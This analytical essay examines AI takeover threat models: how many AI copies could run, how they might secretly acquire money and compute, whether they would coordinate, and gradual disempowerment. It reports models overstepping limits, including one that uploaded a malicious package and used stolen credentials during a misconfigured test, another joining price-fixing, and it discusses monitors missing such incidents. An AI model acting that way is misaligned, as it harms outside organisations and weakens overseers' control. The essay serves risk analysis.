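In Karnofsky's argument, the company that trains the first human-level AI can immediately run an enormous number of copies. The copies earn money and rent more hardware, which runs more copies. They secure some property that people can't or won't shut down, where they build up enough equipment, weapons or access to other people's computers to overpower everyone else. Karnofsky expects the copies to find cheaper ways of running themselves too, but his argument doesn't depend on any AI becoming more intelligent.

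### The copy calculation

Training a large model takes far more computation than running it, much as Microsoft spends far more on developing Windows than a customer spends on using it. The hardware from a training run can therefore run many copies afterwards. Karnofsky adapted his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra on how much computation human-level AI might need, and assumed that it would arrive around 2036:

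- Training takes 10^30 operations.
- Running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second.
- The computation used in training could run one copy for 10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds.
- A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so this is roughly 300 million years of work for one copy, or one year of work for 300 million copies.

That is more than a thousand times the staff of Google at the time, and about 6% of the world's working-age population.

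These inputs are now out of date. Outside estimates put the largest training runs of 2025 at between 10^26 and 10^27 operations, at least a thousand times fewer than Karnofsky assumed. With his other assumptions unchanged, the hardware used for a training run of 10^26 operations could support only about 30,000 copies, roughly the workforce of a large company.

But Karnofsky's calculation leaves out the large amount of hardware that AI companies now own for serving customers, and their models do useful work with less computation than he allowed. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimated that OpenAI could already run tens of millions of digital workers, though only on a narrow set of tasks. Another method in the same Epoch AI article, based on the computing power of the human brain, gave about 100,000.

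*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) gives a newer estimate for the whole world. It starts from projected shipments, for 2025 to 2027, of high-bandwidth memory, the component that currently limits chip production. It then calculates how many top-end chips this memory would allow and multiplies by the number of agents each chip can run at once. With today's best models, the agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. An agent running nonstop works 168 hours a week, or 4.2 full-time jobs, so this is about 33 million to 167 million agents. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

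| Estimate | Hardware counted | AI workers |
|---|---|---|
| Cold Takes | One developer's training hardware, about 2036 | 300 million for a year |
| The same method with a training run of 10^26 operations | One developer's training hardware, about 2025 | 30,000 for a year |
| Denain and colleagues | OpenAI's hardware, 2025 | Tens of millions |
| Epoch AI, brain-based method | OpenAI's hardware, 2025 | 100,000 |
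| Li and Bye, best models | All AI chips projected for 2025–27 | 33–167 million |
| Li and Bye, a cheap model | All AI chips projected for 2025–27 | 1.9 billion |

For OpenAI alone, the two methods' estimates differ about 500-fold because they assume different amounts of computation match an hour of human work. Nobody can settle which amount is right until AI can do the whole job. No single company could run as many agents as the worldwide figures suggest. A company with a fifth of the projected chips could run 7 million to 33 million of the best agents, but only if it stopped training models and serving customers.

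AI copies can also run faster than people. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies at fifty times human thinking speed. Together they would do as much thinking as fifty million people. But the forecast assumes that superintelligent AI and big efficiency gains come first, so it doesn't describe human-level AIs.

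All of these numbers are rising quickly. Total AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The capacity to run agents can grow faster. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that it grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year when computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6. Two more years of 4.6-fold growth would multiply the number of agents by 21.

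This growth also makes the sudden arrival in Karnofsky's story less likely. By the time AI can do everything a remote worker can, tens of millions of slightly weaker agents will probably be at work. Companies and governments will have had some practice managing them, but will also find it harder to do without them.

### What the copies can do

Current AI agents are not yet the all-round remote workers Karnofsky had in mind. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave AI models tasks the research group's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they apply to people. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

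Three weeks later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six models. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but none of the six met the standard for an employee on any task. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so a million identical copies checking one another's reports could all approve the same mistake.

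The test measures ability, not motive, and only at one point in time. The score rose from 65% to 82% between one Fable model and the next, which suggests that the remaining gap may close soon.

Hundreds of millions of new workers would be hard to absorb even if they were all excellent. A commodity trader who acquired a million assistants overnight would have to invent jobs for them, divide them into teams and stop them from duplicating one another's work, and most of them would probably sit idle. Many projects also have to wait for prototypes, trials and permits. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from early design to large-scale production, and a thousand times as many designers wouldn't have made that a thousand times faster.

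Li and Bye have a similar doubt about demand. If only a fifth of the projected computing power served paying customers at today's prices, AI companies would take in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. Even their extraordinary recent growth, if it continued, would bring them to only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Unless demand grows faster, prices will have to fall or many agents will have nothing to do. At the moment, though, supply is short, and *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for AI output is growing much faster than supply.

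So 300 million copies would probably be worth less than 300 million employees in their first year. This objection is weaker if the AIs are pursuing their own project, since they wouldn't need customers. Some projects, such as searching software for security flaws, also divide easily into millions of pieces.

### Where the first resources would come from

An AI could earn money, be entrusted with it or steal it. Earning money for itself would be hard, because an AI's wages go to the company that runs it. To build up its own wealth, an AI would need to control an account and pay for its own computing.

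At current prices, a copy would have to bring in roughly $60 a day to break even. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. A copy that wrote half a million tokens in a working day, the figure Chan and colleagues use, would spend $20 on writing. If it read ten tokens for every one it wrote, that would add $40.

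A good software engineer earns far more than it would cost to run a human-level AI, so the first AI to sell its services secretly might do very well. But anyone else could rent the same model and undercut it. With millions of identical workers available, competition would push the price of their work down towards the cost of running them, and most of the profit would go to whoever owned the chips. The AIs could do half the world's office work and still have no savings. I think this is the best reason to doubt that large numbers alone would make AIs wealthy.

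AI agents also ran shops poorly in early experiments. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model found suppliers, set prices and answered customers. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, gave discounts to employees who asked, and passed up an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15. The shop lost money, though newer models did better in a second round later that year. The early failures happened because the model was easily persuaded and poor at judging profit, and it showed no sign of trying to keep money for itself.

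AISI tested related skills in 2025 with RepliBench, a set of tasks that an AI would have to master to spread and support itself without human help. Given ten attempts at each task, the best model scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. It could rent servers from cloud companies, but it struggled with the identity checks that financial services require. Today's models are much stronger, so these results are a lower bound on what AIs can do now. AISI also told the models what to do, so the tests measured only whether they could do it.

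An AI entrusted with money avoids most of these difficulties. The manager in the pension-fund example needs no savings or false identity. Delegation across a whole society is a separate route to takeover, but an agent might misuse its authority even within a single business. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 took part in price-fixing in a business test and rationalised it, although it had earlier called the practice unethical. The extra profit would have gone to the business, so this is evidence of bad conduct in a trusted job, not of an AI enriching itself.

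Theft can be quick, but its gains are often small or short-lived. METR (2026) reports that in March 2026 human attackers stole a key that gave access to AI models at METR's expense and used up a substantial amount of credit. An AI might do the same, though the key's owner can cancel it. The skills involved are getting cheaper. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a controlled test in which an open-weight model built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each.

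None of these sources would easily support a large population in secret. At $20 to $60 a day each, a million copies would cost between $7 billion and $22 billion a year. Anthropic's total spending on computing was close to $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A hidden customer running a million copies would be one of the largest buyers of computing in the world. A thousand copies would cost at most $22 million a year, a small company's budget, but a thousand extra workers would be too few to take resources by force of numbers.

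That protection could weaken quickly. By Li and Bye's figures, a cheap model allows roughly ten to sixty times as many agents on the same chips. Stewart reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices fell for any other transformative technology in history.

Karnofsky also considers a cautious world that allows human-level AI on only a few chips. A single escaped AI could then fill all the unused hardware with copies, so he borrows Carl Shulman's description of such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". In 2026, however, little hardware is unused. An AI that wanted more chips would have to outbid a paying customer or take capacity from one, and the customer would probably complain.

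### What models did when they reached real systems

Some of the best evidence on motive comes from four accidents, covered in Anthropic's September 2026 assessment, in which Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems during security tests. In each test, a model had to find hidden information on a fictional target. The models were told they had no internet access, but an outside partner had set up the tests wrongly and they were online. The incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

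In the most serious incident, a single copy of Claude Mythos 5, acting without help, uploaded a malicious package to the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a real security company's database. Along the way, it tried to find a way to pay for a phone number but failed.

Anthropic found that the models pursued the task recklessly and tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed, without checking, that the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped once it realised its mistake, but it continued in most reruns. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make the danger clearer, the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated test based on the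 incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two later models.

The assessment found no goal beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide evidence. Karnofsky assumes a very different motive. A model that breaks into a company to finish an exercise is dangerous, but it has no evident reason to keep what it took once the exercise is over. The incidents do show that a model can go far beyond its permissions without having a larger goal.

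They may also be fairly rare. METR found no agents hacking outsiders in an initial scan of its own tests. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case, reported by AISI, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after testers deliberately gave it access.

### Would the copies act together?

Copies of one model have the same weights, the numbers that training produces, so they all have whatever goals training gave them. If those goals led the copies to pursue the same outcome, they would have much less trouble conspiring than humans, who have to find one another and worry about informers.

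But copies of the same model can still be rivals. For example, a buyer and a seller might each use a copy to negotiate a price. If the model aims to do well at whatever job it has, the copies are opponents. If it aims to bring about a particular state of the world, they share a goal and may pursue it at both customers' expense. Current evidence fits the first case better, since the models in Anthropic's incidents were all pursuing the tasks they had been given.

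Anthropic saw no attempt at coordination in those incidents, but each run involved one copy working alone, so there was little opportunity for it. The 1,200 OpenAI agents that set up their own message board are more informative because they show that agents can organise themselves without instructions. These agents too, however, were working on a test people had given them.

Having more copies also makes a plan harder to keep secret. Suppose each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of giving the plan away. With a million copies, the chance that it stays secret is (1 − 10^−6)^1,000,000, or about 37%. With ten million, it is about 1 in 22,000. These figures assume that copies slip independently. Identical copies might all stay silent or all slip in the same situation, so the true chance of secrecy could be far higher or far lower.

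Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts that they would be enough. He points out that in a revolution, people can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance to win together. He also predicted that scattered cases of AI misbehaviour would not stop the world from using AI, and so far he has been right. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* in July 2026, and by November it was selling a more capable model.

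Anthropic responded by adding live monitors, which reliably caught the same behaviour in the company's tests. But a separate monitor that reads models' written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. Better monitoring could make coordination much riskier for the AIs if someone acts on the alarms.

A common reply to Karnofsky is that many companies and governments will have AI, so their systems will keep one another in check. He answers that this won't help if the AIs cooperate against people, because only the total strength of each side would then matter. He is right, but this would require cooperation between different companies' models as well as among copies of the same model. Models from rival companies are trained differently, and nobody has shown that they would share goals.

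### Power, chips and repairs

Every copy runs on a chip in a building that people maintain, using electricity that people supply. Technicians replace broken parts, engineers keep the power stations running, and a single chip factory relies on many specialised suppliers. AIs without bodies can't do this work, so if they killed or drove off the people who do, they would lose the hardware and electricity they need to run.

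Electricity would run out before the chips wore out. A data centre cut off from the grid can run only until its backup generators use up their fuel, typically within hours or days. If a tenth of the chips failed each year and nobody made any more, half would still be working after about six and a half years.

This is a strong argument against a sudden extermination by human-level AIs, but a resource takeover doesn't require one. No city grows all its own food, but cities can buy it from farmers. AIs that controlled enough money could likewise pay people to run the power stations. Many of those people would keep working anyway, since they need the electricity at home too.

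This dependence gives people a way to fight back. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, so two governments could in principle shut down most of it. They would be reluctant to do so if hospitals, banks and armies relied on the same machines.

Cold Takes accepts that the threat of shutdown would make things harder for the AIs. Karnofsky thinks a large population of them would still find a safe base, perhaps one that human allies officially owned, or one with enough weapons that governments hesitated to attack it. But an ally who owns the site can change sides, and a government that won't attack a base can still freeze its money, cut its power and blockade it. Karnofsky compares a well-defended base to a small country, but a small country has citizens who can repair things, and an AI base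 might not.

Robots would remove this dependence, and an automated industry could build them in large numbers within years. Until then, AIs might direct a great deal of wealth and still lose it to people willing to put up with the disruption.

### Failure with no leader

Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like* describes a takeover that requires no headquarters or conspiracy. Karnofsky recommends it as a fuller treatment of this kind of scenario. The essay has two stories, and the relevant one is about automated systems that all fail at once.

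The scenario begins with ordinary training, which favours AI systems that perform well. Some might perform well because they seek influence and good behaviour is the best way to get it. Their owners would be pleased and give them more work. Over the years, such systems would come to run much of the economy for thousands of companies and governments.

Then a shock occurs, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. In the confusion, a few systems stop cooperating because they can gain more by keeping what they control than by pleasing their owners. The disruption they cause pushes other systems into unfamiliar conditions, and those begin to fail too. By the time people understand what is happening, they can't take back control because they can no longer run things without the machines. This can happen without any AI signaling the others or getting ahead of them.

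The danger depends on how similar the systems are. Suppose a hundred companies each have an AI with a 1% chance of failing badly in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all of them fail in the same year is 10^−200. If all hundred use the same model and the cause is a flaw in that model, the chance is 1%. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the same point about institutions that share models, infrastructure or ways of making decisions. The Anthropic incidents are a small real example, since tests built by a single partner exposed four different models to the open internet.

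But a failure that happens everywhere at once is not necessarily a takeover. If every bank's AI froze on the same morning, there would be chaos, but the frozen systems wouldn't control anything. Christiano's story also requires systems that seek influence and keep it after the shock, and there is much less evidence for that than for shared flaws. Sienicki and Sienicki rightly say that evidence for one step of such a story doesn't support the others.

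This scenario does not need an intelligence explosion. Slow growth might even make it more likely, by giving companies time to dismantle their older ways of working. An electricity company with staffed control rooms and practiced engineers could disconnect a misbehaving AI and keep operating, but if it had let those people go ten years earlier, it would first have to find others who remembered how to do the work.

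## How control could pass to AI without a seizure

An electricity company might make the ordinary business decision to replace its engineers with software that runs the grid more cheaply. This involves no plot, and the software need not be smarter than the engineers. But if companies, governments and households keep making decisions like this for decades, people could end up with little say over the economy even though nobody seized it.

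*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gave the usual name to the possibility that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces them, with no single seizure of power. The argument doesn't require a sudden jump in AI's abilities or AI systems that seek power, but it assumes that AI eventually becomes a better or cheaper substitute for people in almost every role. For people to lose influence completely, those roles must include physical work such as soldiering.

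### Why institutions need people

People influence institutions deliberately by voting, striking or shopping elsewhere. They also influence them without trying to, because institutions need people to work, pay taxes and fight wars, and so have to keep them alive, fairly well educated and willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence may matter more, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

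Most of people's influence over the economy comes from their wages. About 60% of American output goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. A café sells what its customers like because they have money, and they get that money mainly by working. If AI does the work instead, the money goes to whoever owns the AI, and businesses have less reason to make what everyone else wants.

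Employers would have plenty of reasons to switch to AI, including that it requires no minimum wage or social security contributions. Expectations could also speed up the change. If students think AI will soon do an accountant's job, fewer of them will train as accountants, and firms will have little choice but to buy the AI. People might still be richer than today while directing a shrinking share of the economy, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some people cannot afford necessities.

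Destructive ideologies have always faced a limit, because a belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to die out with them. This limit on culture weakens if AI can write, spread and respond to ideas by itself. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, manipulative character that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Even models from other companies could then imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. The harm was slight, but the character survived partly because machines reproduce it easily.

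Governments depend on their citizens for taxes and for police officers and soldiers, who can refuse to fire on the population they come from. A government that funded itself by taxing AI companies and kept order with machines would need much less cooperation from its citizens.

### How a loss in one place weakens the others

The obvious remedy for lost wages is to tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. That would meet people's basic needs, but it would also make citizens depend on the government for money, when governments have so far depended on citizens for taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. The state solves the economic problem, but people then have to rely on it to keep serving their interests just as its own reasons for doing so are weakening.

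Similarly, a government could protect culture by regulating manipulative AI content, but it would gain more power over what people read. If voters took more direct control of the government, anyone who could manipulate them would gain influence too. Companies that profit from automation could spend some of the profits on lobbying against limits to it, much as the tobacco industry spent decades influencing laws and public attitudes.

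These connections could also help people recover. If a country's elections still worked, voters could use them to break up an AI monopoly or give every citizen a share of it. Kulveit and colleagues show that the usual defences can fail together, which is a good reason not to count them as independent, but they don't show that the defences will fail.

### Measurable goals, automated trade and accumulating damage

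In the first scenario of Christiano's 2019 essay on AI failure, AI that learns by trial and error gets good at whatever its trainers can measure. A political campaign can test thousands of messages to see which gets Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't use that method to find out whether electing Alice would bring about the society Bob wants. Similarly, an AI told to cut reported crime might do so by making crimes harder to report.

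At first, people notice such failures and correct them. As the world becomes more complicated, they also come to rely on AI to make the corrections, and that AI pursues measurable targets of its own. The figures look good, and for a while people do get richer, so even experts disagree about whether anything is wrong.

Christiano's story adds a reason why AI's decisions could drift away from what people want, even if nobody lost a job or a vote. The drift may not be very gradual, though. In the discussion under the essay, he said that much faster progress would probably follow soon afterwards, so people might have only a short time to change course. The story can begin without an intelligence explosion, but he expects something close to one before it ends.

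The AI researcher Andrew Critch looked at markets instead of individual systems in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his main story, companies buy software that does their managers' jobs, and those that don't buy it fall behind. Highly automated firms in materials, property, construction and utilities begin trading mostly with one another because they can close deals faster that way. Eventually this "production web" can run without companies outside it. It still sells people wonderful goods at very low prices, so there are no grounds to punish it under competition law, which is based on harm to consumers. Even the firms' directors can't tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the factories for their basic needs and can't stop them. The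 factories then use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need to live.

Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks automating themselves instead of being bypassed, but the ending stays the same. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Fixing one company or one AI model might therefore change very little, because competition would push another to take its place.

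But a company that faithfully served its shareholders could also automate completely, trade in the same network at the same speed, and pay out the profits. So although competition explains why people stop managing the companies, it doesn't explain why they stop receiving the profits. Critch's companies stop serving people because training has given the companies goals that nobody fully understands, so the story relies on misaligned AI as well as competition.

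Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive risk, an abrupt event that destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, from accumulative risk. In accumulative risk, smaller harms weaken society over time until another shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. The paper's illustrative scenario for 2040 combines convincing fake media, hacked household devices, engineered diseases, mass surveillance and the loss of nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Kasirzadeh connects existential risk with harms that people usually discuss as separate social problems.

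Accumulative risk and gradual disempowerment both develop slowly, but Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario ends with broken institutions, while the institutions in *Gradual Disempowerment* might work better than ever as people lose influence over them. A collapsed economy is a catastrophe, but it counts as an AI takeover only if AI directs what is left.

### When legal title stops conferring control

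Suppose a thousand people own a freight company worth $10 billion, which earns them $500 million a year, a 5% return. They let an AI choose its investments, buy its supplies and handle its contracts and lawsuits. The AI is useful but not entirely loyal, and each year it spends some of the profit on computing capacity that the owners wouldn't have approved.

If the AI diverts D dollars every year, the loss is worth D/0.05, or 20 × D, to the owners today. Replacing the AI costs C. Owners who care only about money will replace it if 20 × D is more than C, so they will put up with a yearly diversion of up to 5% of C.

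| Cost of replacing the AI | Diversion the owners will tolerate each year | Share of profit |
|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $15 million | 3% |
| $2 billion | $100 million | 20% |
| $6 billion | $300 million | 60% |
| $10 billion | $500 million | 100% |

In the first year, the company still has dispatchers and buyers who could run it in an emergency, and replacing the AI would cost $300 million. Ten years later, those people have left. The suppliers' AI systems have negotiated contracts that no employee has read, and the trucks work only with the existing software. Replacing the AI would now cost $6 billion. The owners still own all their shares, but their best option is to let the AI take more than half of the profit.

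The owners no longer control the company, even though they still own it, once they can't afford to reverse the AI's decisions. In this example, they lose the last of their control when replacing the AI would cost as much as the company is worth, but they lose most of their bargaining power well before then.

The owners could be in a worse position than the calculation suggests, because it assumes that they notice the diversion and can find a more faithful manager. It also assumes that the law will be enforced. The owners depend on courts and police to uphold their claims as shareholders, and if AI also prepares the evidence, drafts the judgments and keeps the share register, the owners need AI's help to enforce their rights against AI. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people can keep formal authority after losing effective influence. They add that people routinely delegate decisions while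 keeping ways to change the goals and the rules, and that this is not alarming.

If one company in this position shut down for six months to change its software, its rivals could carry the freight. If every freight company had the same problem, shutting them all down would leave shops without food, so the owners would be under enormous pressure to leave the AI in place.

If told to step aside, an obedient AI would explain the contracts, train the new staff and hand over the passwords, so it could remain easy to replace no matter how long it had been in charge.

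### Whether aligned AI would prevent it

Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could be disempowered even if each AI system were aligned with its designers' intentions. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of their paper, replies that without misaligned AI, a few people would probably become very powerful rather than everyone being disempowered.

According to the critique, people would still own capital after their wages disappeared. If AI systems earned nothing, all income would go to human owners. If they earned wages, competition between copies might keep their pay very low, and governments could tax it. People with money would still choose what to read and watch, so they would shape the culture even if AI produced all of it. The leaders of the main countries and AI companies would also have truthful AI advisers to warn them that they were about to lose power. There would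 be only a few dozen such leaders, and the critique argues that there is no good reason they couldn't agree to prevent this. Its rough guess is that well-aligned AI leaving everyone powerless is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

The critique also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad at all, since people are often selfish and incompetent, and an aligned AI might give them more effective control over their situation. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, similarly argues that for individuals, deferring to an AI is not harmful in itself, but can be if it distorts their view of reality or replaces their values with judgements that aren't really theirs.

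A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* defended the original claim in a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. The co-author imagined several states in an arms race, each with a perfectly loyal AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate a treaty, or they might become so good at making binding threats that no treaty was possible. The co-author was unsure which would happen, and said it depends on whether collective problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter.

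I think the critique is right about takeover in the strict sense. An arms race between obedient AI systems could be ruinous, but people would still be giving the orders. But aligning AI with its owners does much less for people who own nothing, and by the critique's own account, only a small fraction of people would have significant capital.

Partly aligned AI is a harder case. According to the critique, the problem probably wouldn't last, since people would put millions of AI systems to work on fixing it. But the critique also describes a scenario in which it might persist. About twenty companies compete to sell AI, and customers prefer products that flatter them and play down long-term dangers. Many people come to think it's fine for AI to spend some resources on its own projects. Those who object use AI less and start fewer companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. This scenario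 is speculative, but it doesn't require a power-seeking AI or an intelligence explosion.

### Property, votes and the oil states

Even people who own capital might lose their influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by Millidge that England's landed aristocracy started the Industrial Revolution in a very strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Savers who own a small share of every public company would do better, but only if the most successful AI businesses sold shares to the public.

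People without capital would have to rely on politics. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, predicts that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Pensioners are an encouraging precedent, because politicians compete for their votes even though most no longer work and many live largely on public money. The precedent is imperfect, though, because pensioners live among workers who expect to retire and whom governments need.

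Oil states are a less encouraging precedent. Political scientists call a country a "rentier state" if its government is funded mainly by income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on its citizens' work. Binder argues that rulers with oil wells can ignore their people and often do, and that full automation "could make every state a petrostate". Governments have had to answer to citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers and soldiers. Binder compares those citizens to horses, which farms and armies needed until engines replaced them.

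*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue for taxing AI before governments lose interest in their citizens. It says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which isn't true of Saudi Arabia or Oman, where the state spends much of its oil money on jobs, subsidies and services. Those two countries are better evidence that people can lose political influence, or never gain it, while remaining fairly comfortable. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. The comparison therefore suggests that countries should secure their citizens' rights before revenue from AI arrives.

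Oil states still need human soldiers and officials, who can mutiny or resign. Full automation would remove that check, so the result could be worse than anything the oil states have experienced. But because people run all these states, their example is evidence that a few people might stop needing everyone else, and it isn't evidence that AI would stop obeying those few.

### Whether competition forces people out

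According to Kulveit and colleagues, companies that insist on close human oversight will lose to those that don't, and countries face the same pressure. If some countries gave up the economic benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies might be the ones where people had the least say.

How much this matters depends on the cost of oversight. Suppose two groups of companies start at the same size. The first pays for human review and grows 8% a year, while the second doesn't and grows 10%. After thirty years, the first group still makes up about 37% of the total, which is a serious decline but slow enough for voters to respond. In an economy that doubles every year, companies that grew 90% a year instead of 100% would fall to the same share in ten years. In an industry with very thin profits, companies that paid for review might go bankrupt.

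A law that applies to everyone removes the disadvantage, at least within one country. Airlines don't lose business by obeying safety rules that their rivals also have to obey. Between countries this takes a treaty, and the temptation to cheat grows with the value of full automation. Competition also gives owners no reason to let AI keep the profits. As *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out, someone could stay competitive by letting an unsupervised AI make as much money as possible for them. Competition threatens the supervisor's job much more directly than the owner's income, though owners who stop supervising may not notice when the AI stops serving their interests.

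Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out resistance, and that the many feedback loops described by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues all make matters worse. Societies argue about new technology, organise against it and sometimes reverse course. People also act on what they expect, which is how a rumour can start a run on a healthy bank. Fear of AI might therefore cause upheaval long before AI could replace most workers. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, notes that mass unemployment could also lead to political instability.

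Jedlička is right that a smooth decline over decades is unlikely, and that is a reason to doubt any forecast that extends today's trends without political conflict. But resistance can fail. Christiano's story includes popular reform movements that don't know what to aim at, and states that slow down and then fall behind. In one of Critch's versions, people ask their governments to shut down the automated companies, and the governments find they can't do so without a civil war. To rule out gradual disempowerment, a critic would have to show that opposition is likely to come before replacing AI becomes too expensive.

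### Takeover or human choice

People might want much of this process. Someone who lets an AI manage their savings and is pleased with the results has made a reasonable choice. But like drivers who create a traffic jam without meaning to, millions of people making such choices can produce an outcome that none of them chose.

Even without a plot, a transfer of control to AI would be a takeover if people could no longer reverse it. If voters could put people back in charge without severe hardship but preferred not to, that would be a human choice, though perhaps a foolish one. If a small group of owners could still dismiss the AI while everyone else had lost their income and influence, the result would be an oligarchy. It would become a takeover only once nobody could dismiss the AI.

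### What job figures could show

Job statistics could show early signs of gradual disempowerment, but they would be hard to interpret. For example, a country might have a million fewer office jobs than if its earlier trend had continued, mostly because employers hired fewer people, while the rest of its economy kept adding jobs.

One would expect this pattern if companies were starting to use AI instead of junior office workers. But overhiring during a boom, or higher interest rates that made companies cautious, could produce the same gap. If the decline began before AI could do much office work unsupervised, something else must have started it. The size of the gap would also depend on the assumption that the old trend would have continued.

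Even if AI caused the whole gap, the figures would show only that AI replaces some workers, which is the first step of the argument. Earlier machines also replaced workers, and people found other work and kept their influence. Gradual disempowerment also requires labour's share of total income to fall permanently, and companies and governments to become less responsive to people as a result. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the mechanism more directly, such as by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision. In the freight example, the most useful figure would be the cost of replacing the AI, which a company could estimate by trying to run without it for a week.

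## How speed changes warning, intervention and the risk of war

The value of a warning depends on how quickly the danger is growing and how long people take to respond. For example, if a freight company discovers that it can barely run for a week without its AI, knowing this helps only if there is still time to hire dispatchers.

Suppose officials track the number of robots working without human direction and know the level at which they could no longer intervene. If the number is 1% of that level, it has to double about 6.6 times (log₂ 100) to get there. Suppose also that a government needs three years to draft, pass and enforce a law.

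| Doubling time | Time from 1% of the critical level to the level itself | Share of the critical level at which a three-year response must begin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6.6 years | 12.5% |
| 6 months | 3.3 years | 1.6% |
| 3 months | 20 months | 0.02% |
| 1 month | 6.6 months | Too small to measure |

The government can wait to act until robots are common if their number doubles every year. If the number doubles every three months, it has to start when there are only about one four-thousandth as many robots as the critical number, which almost everyone would call an overreaction. Real officials would also not know the critical number.

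AI could also make the response faster. Chan and colleagues think defenders could keep pace best where everything is digital, since an AI that finds a security flaw can help write the patch. Keeping pace is harder in biology. AI might speed up the design of both a virus and a vaccine, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to each person. An intelligence explosion would outpace normal lawmaking, so Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in.

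### The case for gradual growth

In a gradual takeoff, many problems should appear early, in systems too weak to do great harm. *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* argues that companies would then find misaligned behaviour in their ordinary products and pay many people to fix it. In a fast takeoff, the danger would never become much more obvious than it was before the takeoff, so people who were already worried would do most of the alignment research.

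*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* adds that governments usually regulate in response to experience, and that people need practice living with AI before they can defend themselves against it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly human-level AI.) Engineers could also use each generation of AI to check the next, which should work better when the gap between generations is small. As Kokotajlo's retraction implies, a project that advances gradually also has more trouble getting far ahead of its rivals.

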